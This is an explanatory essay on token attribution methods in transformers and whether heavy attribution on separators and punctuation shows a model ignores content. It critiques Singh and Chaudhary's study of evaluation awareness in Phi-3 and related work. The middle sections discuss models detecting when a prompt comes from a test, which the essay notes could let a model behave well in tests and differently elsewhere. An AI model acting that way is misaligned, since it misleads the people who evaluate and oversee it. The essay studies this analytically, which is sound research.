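# Attribution to structural tokens as evidence that a transformer ignores content

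## Structural tokens, attribution mass and the inference from one to the other

An attribution method scores each token of an input text (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) for its contribution to a model's output. When researchers apply these methods to transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, they often find large scores on tokens that have no subject matter of their own, such as the marker that opens the text, the separator between two sentences, a full stop, or the tags that divide one turn of a chat from the next. Some conclude that the model responds to format and ignores what the text says. Others think that attention to these tokens may have little effect on the output, that the attribution method may be at fault, or that the separators may hold information about the words around them.

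In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked small language models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, then traced the answers back to the prompt's tokens. In Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens received about 70% of the attribution. Singh and Chaudhary took this as a hint that the model matches surface patterns and does not understand the evaluation. Whether that inference is sound depends on what attribution scores measure, and therefore on how a transformer processes text.

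### How a transformer turns text into an output

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a vector for each entry in the vocabulary, called the token's embedding, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, adds to this embedding a vector for the token's position and another for the segment it belongs to (first or second sentence), as Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky explain in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020).

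These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Before the first layer, the vector for "film" depends only on that word and its place in the text. After that, attention makes it depend on other words too.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes, for position $i$, a weight $a_{i,j}$ on every position $j$ that it can draw on. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation in roughly this form:

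$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are hidden states from the layer below, the four $W$ matrices are learned in training, and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one, so a head cannot turn off its output by giving every position a weight near zero. Position $j$ contributes its weight multiplied by a vector, so even a large weight adds little if the vector is very short.

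After the attention step, a feed-forward network processes each position separately, and its output goes to the next layer. After the final layer, a language model converts the last position's hidden state into one number, called a logit, for each possible next token. A classifier built on BERT usually computes its answer from the hidden state at a single special position.

BERT's attention heads can draw on positions in both directions. In decoder-only models such as GPT and Llama, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The hidden state at the first position is therefore the same whatever text follows, while the hidden state at a sentence's final full stop can include information from every word before it.

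### Which tokens count as structural

A structural token marks or divides the text and does not state its subject matter. A content token belongs to the words that carry the meaning of the input. The structural tokens that come up most often are these:

- special tokens, which the tokenizer or a template adds and no writer types, such as BERT's [CLS] at the start of the input, its [SEP] at the end of each segment, or the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) of many newer models;
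- chat-template markers, which are special tokens too, such as the one that ends a speaker's turn in Llama 3;
- punctuation, such as the full stop;
- delimiters, such as the closing bracket after the letter of a multiple-choice option;
- layout tokens, such as the line break.

Researchers define structural tokens differently. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes Llama 3's start-of-text, header and end-of-turn markers from all attribution, along with a newline marker, on the ground that they carry no semantic content from the question. It keeps punctuation and common function words because their scores may reflect something the model has learned. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which studies the influence of training data rather than input tokens, sorts left delimiters, right delimiters and formatting tokens into separate classes.

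Function words are hard to classify as structural or content tokens. "The" and "in" carry little information about a text's subject, but they don't mark or divide the text either, and "not" can reverse its meaning. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, used a list of words that co-occur strongly with one label in the training data. The top of the list is a mix of function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. On MNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the highest-scoring word came from the top of the list in 25.3% of samples. This figure covers all sorts of predictive words, so the share for structural tokens must be smaller. Structural tokens can also affect meaning, as when a question mark turns a statement into a question.

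### Families of attribution method

Token attribution gives each input position one score for a single prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes the score as signed if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down. Attribution methods differ a good deal in what they compute.

The method that takes the least computation is to use attention weights as scores, from one head or averaged over many. An attention weight is the fraction of a head's total weight that one position gives to another, so it is never negative. It shows which positions a head draws from, but not how much each one contributes to the head's output or what later layers do with that output.

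Gradient methods measure how steeply the output would change if the token's embedding moved slightly. Some researchers use the length of the gradient vector as the score. Others multiply the gradient by the embedding, which is called gradient × input. Both can understate a token's contribution where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

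Their remedy was Integrated Gradients (IG). It starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as all-zero embeddings. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way. Summed over the $d$ dimensions of token $i$'s embedding, the score is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (x_{i,k} - x'_{i,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\, d\alpha$$

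where $F$ is the output under study, for instance the logit of one label. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property they call completeness, and that any input the function does not depend on gets a score of zero. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a number of steps, often 50. They also have to choose the baseline, and that choice can move attribution mass onto structural tokens.

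Removal methods, or occlusion, delete or replace a token and measure the change in the output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines one such score as the log of the ratio between the probability of the model's response given the full prompt and its probability given only the prompt's other tokens. Removal is the most direct test of the four families, but a text with a token deleted or replaced may be unlike anything in the training data. Also, if two words both indicate that a film is good, removing either one may change the output very little.

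A further family, relevance propagation, starts from the output and passes a fixed total backwards through the network layer by layer.

### Attribution mass and enrichment

To say that "most of the attribution" falls on structural tokens, one needs a way to add up the scores. The usual quantity is attribution mass, the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on a group of tokens. For a group $S$ in a text of $n$ tokens,

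$$M(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} |A_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i|}$$

Mass grows with the size of the group, so it needs a comparison. Enrichment divides the group's mass by its share of the tokens:

$$E(S) = \frac{M(S)}{|S|/n}$$

An enrichment of 1 means that the group holds exactly as much mass as its numbers would lead one to expect.

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "[CLS] good film . [SEP]", and an attribution method explains its score for the label "positive" as follows.

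| Token | [CLS] | good | film | . | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

The absolute values sum to 1.00. The three structural tokens account for 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70 of that, so their mass is 70%, which could suggest that the model relies mostly on them. With the signs left in, the total is 0.30, and the structural tokens supply 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.10, or one third of it. [CLS] and [SEP] cancel, and the two words supply the other two thirds. The enrichment is 0.70 / 0.60, about 1.17, because three of the five tokens are structural. The maximum enrichment for this text is 1.67, which would require the words to score zero. In a longer text where one token in ten was structural, the same 70% would be an enrichment of 7 and much harder to dismiss.

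The mass also depends on which tokens may receive a score. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran IG on OLMoE, an open language model, as it answered 120 short factual questions. Chat-template tokens received 36% of the absolute mass, the part of the answer the model had already written received 29%, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. Much of the template's share went to BOS, which is an attention sink in this model, meaning that it receives very high attention weight but contributes little information. If Nguyen had left the template tokens out of the sum, the question's share would have risen to about 39% with no change in the model or the scores.

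Nguyen warns that finding most of the mass on the model's own earlier words does not show that the prompt did not matter. The scores measure only what helped to predict the next token, and the earlier words may themselves be there because of the prompt. When Nguyen held those words fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt's tokens changed considerably, with an average of only 56% of the top five staying in the top five.

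Enrichment also has a weakness, because a group can score high due to some other property its members share. In *TAME*, a study of models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, Masud and Parvez (2026) computed the same ratio for tokens in the training responses. Among the highest-scoring tokens, words of unwarranted certainty such as "completely" and "safe" held 12.9% of the mass but made up only 5.3% of all tokens, an enrichment of 2.4. But hard-to-predict tokens tended to score higher regardless of meaning. When they compared only tokens of similar predictability, the enrichment held up in a Llama model (a median of 1.86) but nearly vanished in a Qwen model (1.10). For structural tokens, the obvious confounder is position, since [CLS] and BOS always come first.

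### A measured case: punctuation in review classifiers

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the share of attention that goes to punctuation. Their model was an LSTM with a single attention step on top, rather than a transformer. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention, 2.6 times its share of the tokens. The corresponding figures were 10.5% and 34.0% for Amazon reviews, and 11.6% and 23.0% for pairs of Quora questions, where the task was to spot paraphrases.

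Yet the Yelp classifier labelled 95.6% of the test reviews correctly, which it could not have done from punctuation alone. Mohankumar and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the hidden states within a text. They measured the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of them all, which was 0.53 on Yelp, against 0.14 for vectors pointing in random directions. If the hidden states are very similar, any weighted average of them is much the same, so changing the weights has little effect. On several datasets, randomly shuffling the attention weights did change the output only slightly. They suggest that each hidden state had come to summarise the whole context, so that attention to a full stop was partly attention to the words before it.

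They then trained a second model with a penalty on this similarity. On Yelp, the similarity fell to 0.06 and punctuation's share of the attention fell to 3.1%, while accuracy stayed at 95.4%. On Amazon, punctuation's share of the attention fell only to 13.8%, still slightly above its share of the tokens. The correlation between attention weights and IG scores on Yelp rose from 0.40 in the original model to 0.79 in the second, so a large mass under one method did not guarantee a large mass under another. These numbers don't carry over to transformers, which have many attention heads across many layers, but they do show that a classifier can be accurate with much of its attention on punctuation.

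### Shortcuts, and three meanings of "ignores content"

The underlying concern is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world ones. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures that keep this arrangement but falls to random guessing when the positions no longer match, because it has learned location instead of shape. Testing only on pictures with the original arrangement could not reveal this, since location and shape both give the right answer there.

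A structural token can also be a shortcut. Du and colleagues deliberately created one by putting an unusual quotation mark before the second sentence in a tenth of the MNLI training examples labelled "entailment", so that a model could learn to answer from the mark. An attribution score alone can raise the suspicion of a shortcut, but it describes one input under the conditions it came from. Confirming a shortcut requires changing those conditions, because a shortcut is a fact about what happens when they change.

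Saying that a model "ignores content" can also mean different things. On the strongest reading, the output does not vary with the content at all. If an input consists of structure $s$ and content $c$, then $f(s,c) = f(s,c')$ for any other content $c'$. A classifier that answered "test" to every prompt with lettered options, whatever the question, would ignore the content of those prompts in this sense.

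Real cases tend to be milder. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a system that answers questions about images, again built on an LSTM. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, it correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical". But its accuracy fell to 44.3% of the original when every question was left blank, so its answers depended partly on the words of the questions.

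Selective neglect is a weaker failing, in which the output varies with the content, but only with a spurious part of it. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the first sentence mentions raising national saving to 19 and the second says that national savings are 18 now. The right label was "contradiction", but a BERT-based classifier answered "entailment". Du and colleagues blame the number 18, which they count as a shortcut. Because 18 is a content token, someone looking for selective neglect in the attribution mass on separators could miss it completely.

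The third meaning concerns a single attention head that moves no content on a particular input. Rogers and colleagues report the hypothesis that BERT's heads attend to special tokens as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing when the pattern a head responds to is absent. A model with idle heads can still make full use of the text, because other heads can carry the content. Idle heads are therefore not evidence that the model ignores the text entirely, although the same phrase can describe both.

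### The inference, premise by premise

The step from attribution mass to total neglect needs something like the following premises.

1. On inputs of a certain kind, an attribution method puts most of its mass on structural tokens.
2. The scores are faithful: a token's share of the mass reflects how far the model actually used what stood at that position.
3. What stands at a structural position is information about format and nothing else.
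4. If the content tokens hold only a small share of the mass, then changing the content would not change the output.

Therefore, on such inputs, the output depends on the format and not on the content.

The first premise can be checked by measurement, mainly by examining the enrichment and which tokens were allowed to receive a score. Most of the debate in the literature is about the second premise. Researchers who regard attention to BERT's separators as idle reject this premise for attention weights, because the weight is large but adds little to the output. The explanation of first-token attention as an attention sink implies the same objection. Critics of IG's baselines reject the premise for gradient-based scores, because the mass may come from the reference input rather than the model. Experiments can also support the premise by planting a known shortcut and checking whether the scores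 identify it.

Some researchers reject the third premise because they find that separators and punctuation have absorbed information about the surrounding words. How much this matters depends on where in the network the scores apply. The embedding of [SEP] is the same vector in every text, so IG computed at the input embeddings scores the separator itself. A hidden state in an upper layer, however, may already contain a good deal of information about the sentence. This applies to the scores that Du and colleagues report for commas, because they computed IG only for the classifier on top of BERT, with BERT's final hidden states as its input.

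The fourth premise can fail even when every score is correct by the method's own definition. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path, IG gives it the entire score and $x_2$ none. If $x_1$ stands for a separator and $x_2$ for a content word, the structural mass is 100%, but setting the content word to zero still changes the output from 1 to 0. Experiments that swap the content while keeping the structure in place can show whether transformers combine format and content in this way, without relying on attribution scores.

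Mudrakarta and colleagues ran a related test on a system that answers questions about tables. According to IG, function words such as "in" and "the" had more influence than nouns and adjectives on the operations the system chose. When they deleted all such words from the questions, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, so the remaining words were enough for most of the right answers. When they added empty phrases such as "in not a lot of words", accuracy fell to 3.3%. The system was badly over-sensitive to words that should not have mattered, but it was also using the content.

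## The case for reading concentrated mass as reliance on format

Mudrakarta and colleagues could tell over-sensitivity from total neglect because they edited the questions as well as scoring them. The best case for reading concentrated attribution as reliance on format also combines scores with edits. If a few format markers account for most of a decision, and editing them changes the decision, then the model is matching patterns rather than weighing what the text means. Much of the evidence comes from the edit, since it can show that the markers affected the output even if the attribution scores are unfaithful.

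Singh and Chaudhary make a recent version of this case in their work on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell that a prompt comes from a test. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, which would make the test results misleading. Singh and Chaudhary asked whether fairly small models recognise a test from its meaning or its appearance.

### The experiment on Phi-3

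They ran IG on two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 Medium (14 billion). Another model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the 300 prompts, some styled as tests and some as real use. One test prompt asks for the probability of drawing a heart from a deck of cards, lists four options from [A] to [D] and ends with "Answer:". In its real-use counterpart, a developer wants to check the same exercise for a school tutoring app. Other prompts differ in how artificial their names are. For example, a traveller arrives in "Exampleville" in a test prompt, and a user of a travel-diary app has just landed in Kyoto in the real-use version.

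Singh and Chaudhary put each of these texts, the payload, inside a fixed instruction to answer with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". The output they explained was the difference between the two logits at the last position,

$$F = z_{\text{Evaluation}} - z_{\text{Deployment}}$$

so a token with a positive score pushed the model towards "Evaluation". They used 50 steps from a baseline of all-zero embeddings and then set every score outside the payload to zero. This last step helps their case. Chat-template tokens took the largest share of the mass in Nguyen's measurements on OLMoE. With such tokens out of the count, an attention sink at the very start of the input can't have produced the result.

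The top 5% of tokens held about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary describe Mini's high-scoring tokens as multiple-choice delimiters and sterile prompt formatting, and conclude that as models get larger, they move from detecting specific markers to using the whole context.

They had two other lines of evidence, both covering six models. For the first, they asked each model to reason step by step about whether a text came from a test, then had Llama 3.3 70B sort the reasoning traces into categories. "Task formatting" covers cues such as lettered options, and "synthetic inputs" covers artificial names and oversimplified text. "Meta-reasoning" means inferring the purpose behind a prompt, and "memorisation" means recognising a known benchmark. Llama's labels matched human labels 93% of the time.

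For the second, they took 200 prompts that the models confidently classified as tests and had a language model rewrite them to resemble real use. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answer changed from "Evaluation" to "Deployment" after the rewrite.

| Model | Task formatting | Synthetic inputs | Meta-reasoning | Memorisation | Flip rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5% | 52.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 46.5% |
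| Phi-3 Mini | 38.5% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.5% | 39.0% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 28.0% | 32.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% | 48.0% |

The three kinds of evidence are more persuasive together because they have different weaknesses. The traces don't depend on gradients, and the flip rates depend neither on gradients nor on whether a model can explain itself accurately. The two Phi-3 models also differ in the way the format reading predicts. Mini has more concentrated attribution, mentions formatting more often, and changes its answer more often after an edit.

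### Concentration is not structural mass

The 70% is a measure of concentration. If $T$ is the set of the highest-scoring 5% of tokens, the quantity is

$$C_{5\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} |A_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i|}$$

This is the attribution mass of a group selected by the scores themselves. The group's enrichment is 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and the figure for Medium is 9. Neither number can be compared with the enrichment of a group such as punctuation, because a group chosen for its high scores has an enrichment above 1 whenever the scores are unequal.

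Suppose a prompt has 60 tokens, 15 of them structural, and the top three tokens (5%) hold 70% of the attribution mass. If all three are brackets, the structural mass is at least 70% and the enrichment at least 2.8. If all three are content words, the concentration is still 70%, but the structural mass is at most 30% and the enrichment at most 1.2.

The same problem occurs with images. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, point out that randomly shuffling an attribution map's scores among its pixels leaves several common measures of concentration unchanged. One method they tested gave some of the most concentrated maps but was the worst at placing its mass on the pictured object. They trace its concentration to a few large irregularities in the gradient. A steep concentration curve can therefore come from noise, although nobody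 has shown that this happened with Phi-3.

Singh and Chaudhary give examples but do not report how attribution divides among token types, so the share on structural tokens in Phi-3 is unknown. In Mini, high scores fall on the format marker "[B]", but also on "Evaluate the Python expression", an instruction made mostly of content words. Someone who recognised a test from that instruction would be reading the text, though only a small part of it.

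Once tokens have scores, breaking the mass down by token type takes little extra work. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez found that the top 5% of tokens in their training responses held 32% of the mass, which they called heavily concentrated. (Singh and Chaudhary, who score something different, call 45% diffuse, so these terms mean little without a common standard.) They then sorted the tokens by type. Although the responses were bad medical advice, medical vocabulary held only 0.44% of the mass among the top 1% of tokens in the Llama model, while making up 2.9% of all tokens.

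*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports another share of this kind, dividing the positive IG scores on words that invoke an authority by the positive scores on those words and the question combined. The calculation leaves out "scaffold" tokens as semantically neutral, so it could not reveal reliance on format. A similar ratio with brackets, option letters and line breaks in the numerator would have shown whether Phi-3 relies on format.

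Singh and Chaudhary also don't say whether "top 5% of tokens" means positions in a prompt or entries in the pooled vocabulary. They aggregated the scores over all 300 prompts and dropped tokens that occurred fewer than three times. If they summed scores over a pooled list, an opening bracket that occurs four times in every multiple-choice prompt would rise towards the top partly because it is repeated. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) describes this effect in hospital notes, where underscores and other formatting residue often scored high because of their frequency or placement. That study used LIME, which masks random subsets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output.

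The zero baseline is another reason for doubt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, never learn to treat a zero embedding as missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline concentrates attribution on early positions.

### What the prompts, traces and edits varied

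Even a measured structural mass of 70% would be hard to interpret on these prompts. Gpt-oss-120b wrote them around two triggers, format and artificial names, so those were the most obvious cues for telling the two kinds of prompt apart. A model that read every word would still have good reason to use the brackets. The model also had to judge where a text came from, and lettered options are real evidence that a text comes from a benchmark. A model can rely on them for this question and still read the content closely when it has to solve the problem.

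The reasoning traces support the format reading less than they first appear to. Singh and Chaudhary count task formatting and synthetic inputs together as "structural heuristics", and so arrive at 90% or more for the smallest models. But synthetic inputs are about names and wording. "Exampleville" is a content token, and a model that finds it suspicious has understood something about it. Task formatting alone accounts for 38.5% of Mini's traces, and even that category includes "sterile and formal interrogative syntax", which is partly a matter of word choice.

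The traces are also the models' own accounts of how they decided, which Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge may not match the internal computation. They prompted the models to point out "specific structural or semantic evidence", which may have encouraged the models to mention structure.

The flip rates are the most direct evidence because they come from an intervention, but the editor changed many things at once. Its instructions were to recast each prompt as a real-world message, such as an email, to replace generic names with realistic ones, and to remove phrases like "Evaluate the following". It had to keep all code, data and equations intact, but it could drop the lettered options from multiple-choice prompts. A flip might therefore come from a missing bracket, a new name, a deleted instruction or an invented setting.

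One of the published examples was rewritten extensively. The original was a sentiment-analysis task that mentioned an "Agent_001". In the version that the model later classified as deployment, someone called Alex from customer success writes about a diner at a restaurant named La Petite Table. The model was also steered, meaning its hidden states were changed during the run, so the rewriting may not have caused the change in classification alone. Still, the new version added so many facts pointing to real use that a careful human reader would probably have changed their mind too.

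The edit was not closely tied to the attribution scores either. Singh and Chaudhary describe an editor that removes tokens with high positive scores (promoters) and adds phrases with negative scores (inhibitors), but their printed instructions list only some inhibitors and no promoters to remove. They also did not have the editor rewrite an equal amount of low-scoring text for comparison, so the 59.5% for Mini shows that rewriting often changes the answer, but not that the high-scoring markers were responsible.

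Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, came closer to changing the format alone by having a language model recast real user requests as benchmark questions while keeping what the user wanted. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, labelled 94.5% of these as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the probe used format as a cue, but it doesn't show that the model did. After Devbunova trained a probe on data in which format no longer predicted the label, the error fell to 7.2%, so the hidden states did contain information that separated evaluations from real use.

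*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of open models on the same prompts and scored the models' own answers. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.491 when format and context varied separately. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both did very well on test prompts in benchmark format but failed on nearly all real requests in that format. For these two models, the conclusion that Singh and Chaudhary drew about Mini looks about right, and the evidence here comes from controlled prompts, without attribution scores.

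### Two models and a trend with scale

Singh and Chaudhary claim in their title that evaluation awareness shifts from format to context with scale. Their attribution evidence for this is a comparison of two models, Mini and Medium, which differ in more than size. The version of Mini they used accepts about 4,000 tokens, and the version of Medium about 128,000. With only one model at each size, there is no way to tell which difference produced the drop from 70% to 45%.

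The other evidence covers more models and is less orderly. Editing flipped 46.5% of answers from Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, and 48.0% from Phi-3 Medium, the largest. Llama 3 8B had the lowest rate, at 39.0%. Within the Gemma family, the rate rose from 1B to 4B, then fell at 12B. The trend is clearer in the traces, where meta-reasoning and memorisation become much more common in the larger models. But from Gemma 3 4B to 12B, the share of task formatting fell only from 35.5% to 33.5%, while synthetic inputs fell from 58.5% to 32.5%, so most of the shift was away from remarks about names and wording.

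Nayan and colleagues found only a weak relation between model size and performance on ordinary transcripts, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, had a larger effect. Their best result on the prompts that separate format from context was 0.622, from Gemma 3 1B, the model whose traces mention formatting most in Singh and Chaudhary's data.

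*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests another reason attribution might change with model size. It compares Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on instruction-following prompts that the smallest one got wrong. In the larger models, the instruction contributed more towards the right token. But on prompts that the larger models also got wrong, the attribution by prompt segment was nearly the same at all three sizes. The change accompanied correct answers, so a comparison between sizes should also account for how well each model does the task. Singh and Chaudhary don't report how accurately Mini and Medium classified the 300 prompts.

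### Using attribution to nominate shortcuts

A more modest approach uses the same scores but treats a high one as a reason to check the token rather than as proof of a shortcut. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) presents such a procedure for BERT classifiers, mostly ones that label reviews as positive or negative.

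One method starts with the attention from [CLS] to each word in the final layer, averaged over the heads. It multiplies this by the probability of the predicted label and adds a minus sign if that label is negative. Averaging the results over a whole corpus gives each word an importance score, which the method reduces for rare words. The highest-scoring words include some that ought to matter, such as "terrific", and some possible shortcuts, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews.

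To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the same classifier on reviews from another domain. "Good" should matter for restaurants as well as films, while "Spielberg" should not, so they listed the words whose importance differed most between the two. The list still included legitimate words specific to one domain, such as "delicious". They therefore replaced each listed word with near-synonyms and measured the change in accuracy. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction into a positive one, although the meaning was the same. They removed words from the list if replacing them had little effect on accuracy.

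Three crowdworkers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, 2% of the top 50 words were shortcuts by this standard after the first step, 4% after the comparison between domains, and 32% after the synonym test. On Yelp, the share rose from 18% to 30% to 56%. On Amazon kitchen reviews, it was 78% after the first step, since many of the highest-ranked words were brands and utensils, and 100% after the second. The final shares were similar when IG replaced attention, at 34% on SST-2 and 60% on Yelp.

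A reader who took every high-scoring word in the film reviews for a shortcut would therefore have been wrong 49 times out of 50. The crowdworkers' standard is imperfect, because they judged whether a word should matter, not whether the model relies on it. Researchers can avoid this problem by using shortcuts whose effect they control, as *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) does with actors' names.

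Retraining with the confirmed shortcuts masked out brought small gains in new domains. For example, a classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.45% to 72.82% accuracy on film reviews. On a set of biographies in which gender helped predict whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician, retraining shrank the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.48 points to 0.86, but overall accuracy fell from 97.46% to 92.66%.

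The procedure would work less well for structural tokens. A full stop that scored high in film reviews would probably score high in restaurant reviews too, so the comparison between domains would classify it as legitimate. Separators also have no synonyms. One could replace "(A)" with "1.", but Wang and colleagues designed their tests for words.

### DBR, from nomination to training

Later work uses the scores during training. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks each token's share of the absolute attribution over rounds of fine-tuning, as a signal that the model is relying on shortcuts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR* (divergence-based regularization), go further and train a model to depend less on the tokens with the highest scores.

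1. Li and colleagues fine-tune an ordinary BERT on the task. For every training example, they run IG from a zero baseline on the probability of the correct label. They use the length of each token's attribution vector as its score, which discards the sign, and nominate the top three tokens as shortcuts.
2. They train a very small network to predict the label from those three tokens alone. If its predictions are confident, they take the example to be rich in shortcuts. The variance of the predicted probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within a batch, is the example's shortcut degree.
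3. They make a second copy of the example in which the nominated tokens are masked with a probability equal to the shortcut degree. The masking is random and differs from one pass through the data to the next.
4. They train a new BERT to label the original correctly and to give similar predictions for both copies.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(\tilde{x}),\, p(x)\big)$$

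where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\tilde{x}$ is the masked copy, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if the model predicts the same thing with and without the nominated tokens. The weight $\lambda$ was 1.5 or 3, depending on the task.

Li and colleagues explain the random masking with the sentence "The movie I saw last night is so excellent". IG would probably give "excellent" a high score, but a model that learned not to use it would do worse at the task. To measure how much this matters, they also trained a version that always masked all three tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on three tasks, each with an ordinary test set and harder test sets on which common shortcuts fail.

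| Test set | BERT | Always masking | Masking by shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| FEVER Symmetric 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| FEVER Symmetric 2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Masking by shortcut degree raised accuracy on every harder set and hardly changed it on the ordinary ones. Always masking brought no gain on the first FEVER Symmetric set, so it helped not to treat every nominated token as a shortcut. Some earlier methods did better on particular sets. One that gives less weight to easy examples reached 57.4% on PAWS, but its accuracy on QQP fell to 85.2%.

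These gains provide little evidence about format markers. In MNLI, the nominated tokens most closely tied to "contradiction" were "not", "no" and "never", and those tied to "entailment" included "the", "and", "many" and "good". All of these are words, and the negations can determine the right answer. HANS, where the gain was among the largest, tests whether a model assumes that sentences with the same words have the same meaning. That shortcut depends on the relation between two sentences rather than on any single token.

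Li and colleagues also report that the small network in the second step reached 97.25% accuracy on MNLI, but this figure may overstate how often three tokens are enough to decide the label. The full BERT reached only 84.5% on new examples. The small network's test examples came from MNLI's training set, which the first BERT had already seen, and the three tokens were the ones that scored highest for the correct label, so the choice of tokens may have revealed part of the answer.

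Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with three randomly chosen tokens, so it's unclear how much of DBR's benefit comes from the attribution scores. Training a model to give steady predictions under masking might help in any case. Masud and Parvez ran a random control in *TAME*. After ordinary fine-tuning on the medical advice, 8.6% of a small Llama model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Excluding a random 40% of the response tokens from the training loss gave a rate of 8.0%, while excluding the 40% with the highest attribution gave 0.4%. High-scoring tokens also tend to be harder to predict, so excluding them removed more of the loss than the random choice did, which may explain part of the difference.

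## Attention to separators in BERT that adds little to the output

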